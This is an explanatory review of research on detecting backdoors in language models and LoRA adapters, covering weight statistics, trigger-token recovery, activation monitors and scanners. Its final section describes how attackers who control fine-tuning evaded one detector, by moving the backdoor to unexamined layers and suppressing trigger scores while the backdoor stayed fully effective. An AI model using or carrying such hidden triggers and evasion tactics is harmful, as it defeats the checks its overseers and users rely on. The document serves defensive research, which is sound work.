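Many people customize a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can share separately from the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors in the singular values of these weights. They calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices and train a simple classifier on the 20 numbers. The classifier was 100 percent accurate on adapters left out of its training data, across three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

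This method doesn't need the trigger, but it does need examples of backdoored adapters. According to Khilar, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model. A new kind of attack may leave different traces from those in the examples.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters, using the overall size of the adapter's weights. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a result in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. TrojAI, a US government research program, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much worse on large, complex ones.

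Khilar's own method tries to find the trigger itself. It compares the suspect model with a trusted fine-tuned version of the same base model and asks which token the weight differences affect most. If ΔW is the difference in one matrix and xₖ is the internal representation of token k at that layer, the token's raw score is the length

‖ΔW · xₖ‖

averaged over related matrices. This score is unreliable by itself because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation.

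Suppose token A has a raw score of 3.0, while clean models average 2.9 for it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Token B has a raw score of 1.0, while clean models average 0.4 for it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their adjusted scores are 0.5 and 6, so B is the suspicious token even though A's raw score is three times as high.

The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, in two models with about 360 million parameters each. A version that also corrected for differences in training flagged none of six clean models, while the version without the correction flagged two. The method never runs the suspect model, but it requires the base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from that base. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) point out in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* that someone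 who receives a model from a third party rarely has a clean reference.

Finding the trigger this way doesn't locate the neurons a defender would need to prune. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. Deleting the recovered token from prompts worked better, cutting the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 percent across six triggers.

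### Monitoring activations

Other detectors examine activations while the model is running. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags prompts whose activations align unusually strongly with those directions. It reports detecting 93 to 100 percent of prompts with a trigger and falsely flagging less than 1 percent of ordinary ones. Khilar gives the detection range as 56 to 100 percent, perhaps from a later version of the paper.

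*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors on language models. Detectors based on activations had AUCs above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but they did worse on a trigger that depended on context.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. In one test, they sorted prompts into 518 groups, and the group related to a Harry Potter backdoor scored about 5.9 standard deviations above normal. Their threshold is the top 5 percent, so a defender would have to examine about 26 groups. The defender would find the backdoor only if some of the prompts came close to triggering it.

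Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to extract a backdoor's trigger, relying partly on how triggers affect a model's internal behavior. Khilar reports that this approach detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

A defender who correctly guesses a backdoor's payload may still not know which activations to examine. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal traveled separately from the activations that normally represent language. A detector that looked for signs of French in those activations would miss it.

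### Attackers who know the language-model detector

The evidence that an attacker can keep channel sensitivity low comes from Grond, which Xu and Koffas tested on convolutional image classifiers. Similar attacks might work on language models, but those experiments don't show it. For language models, there is direct evidence about other measures.

Activation monitors can fail when an attacker trains a model so that its activations on triggered and clean inputs are hard to tell apart. But Haselhorst and colleagues report that their backdoor became difficult to learn when the attacker also tried to evade their detector. They suggest that their detector's score is inherently linked to the backdoor, though another attacker might find a better way to evade it.

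Khilar tested attackers who control fine-tuning. Some moved the backdoor to layers that the method doesn't examine and disguised the unused layers, and the method failed on all 16 models. Another suppressed the trigger's score in the examined layers. Across two triggers and four levels of suppression, the method never ranked a trigger token first, while the backdoor still worked 100 percent of the time and clean accuracy stayed at 88 percent.

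Even after the suppression, a trigger token ranked first in at least one part of the network in all eight of these models, but other tokens scored higher once Khilar combined the results. A defender could investigate a short list of tokens instead of only the top one, at the risk of more false alarms.
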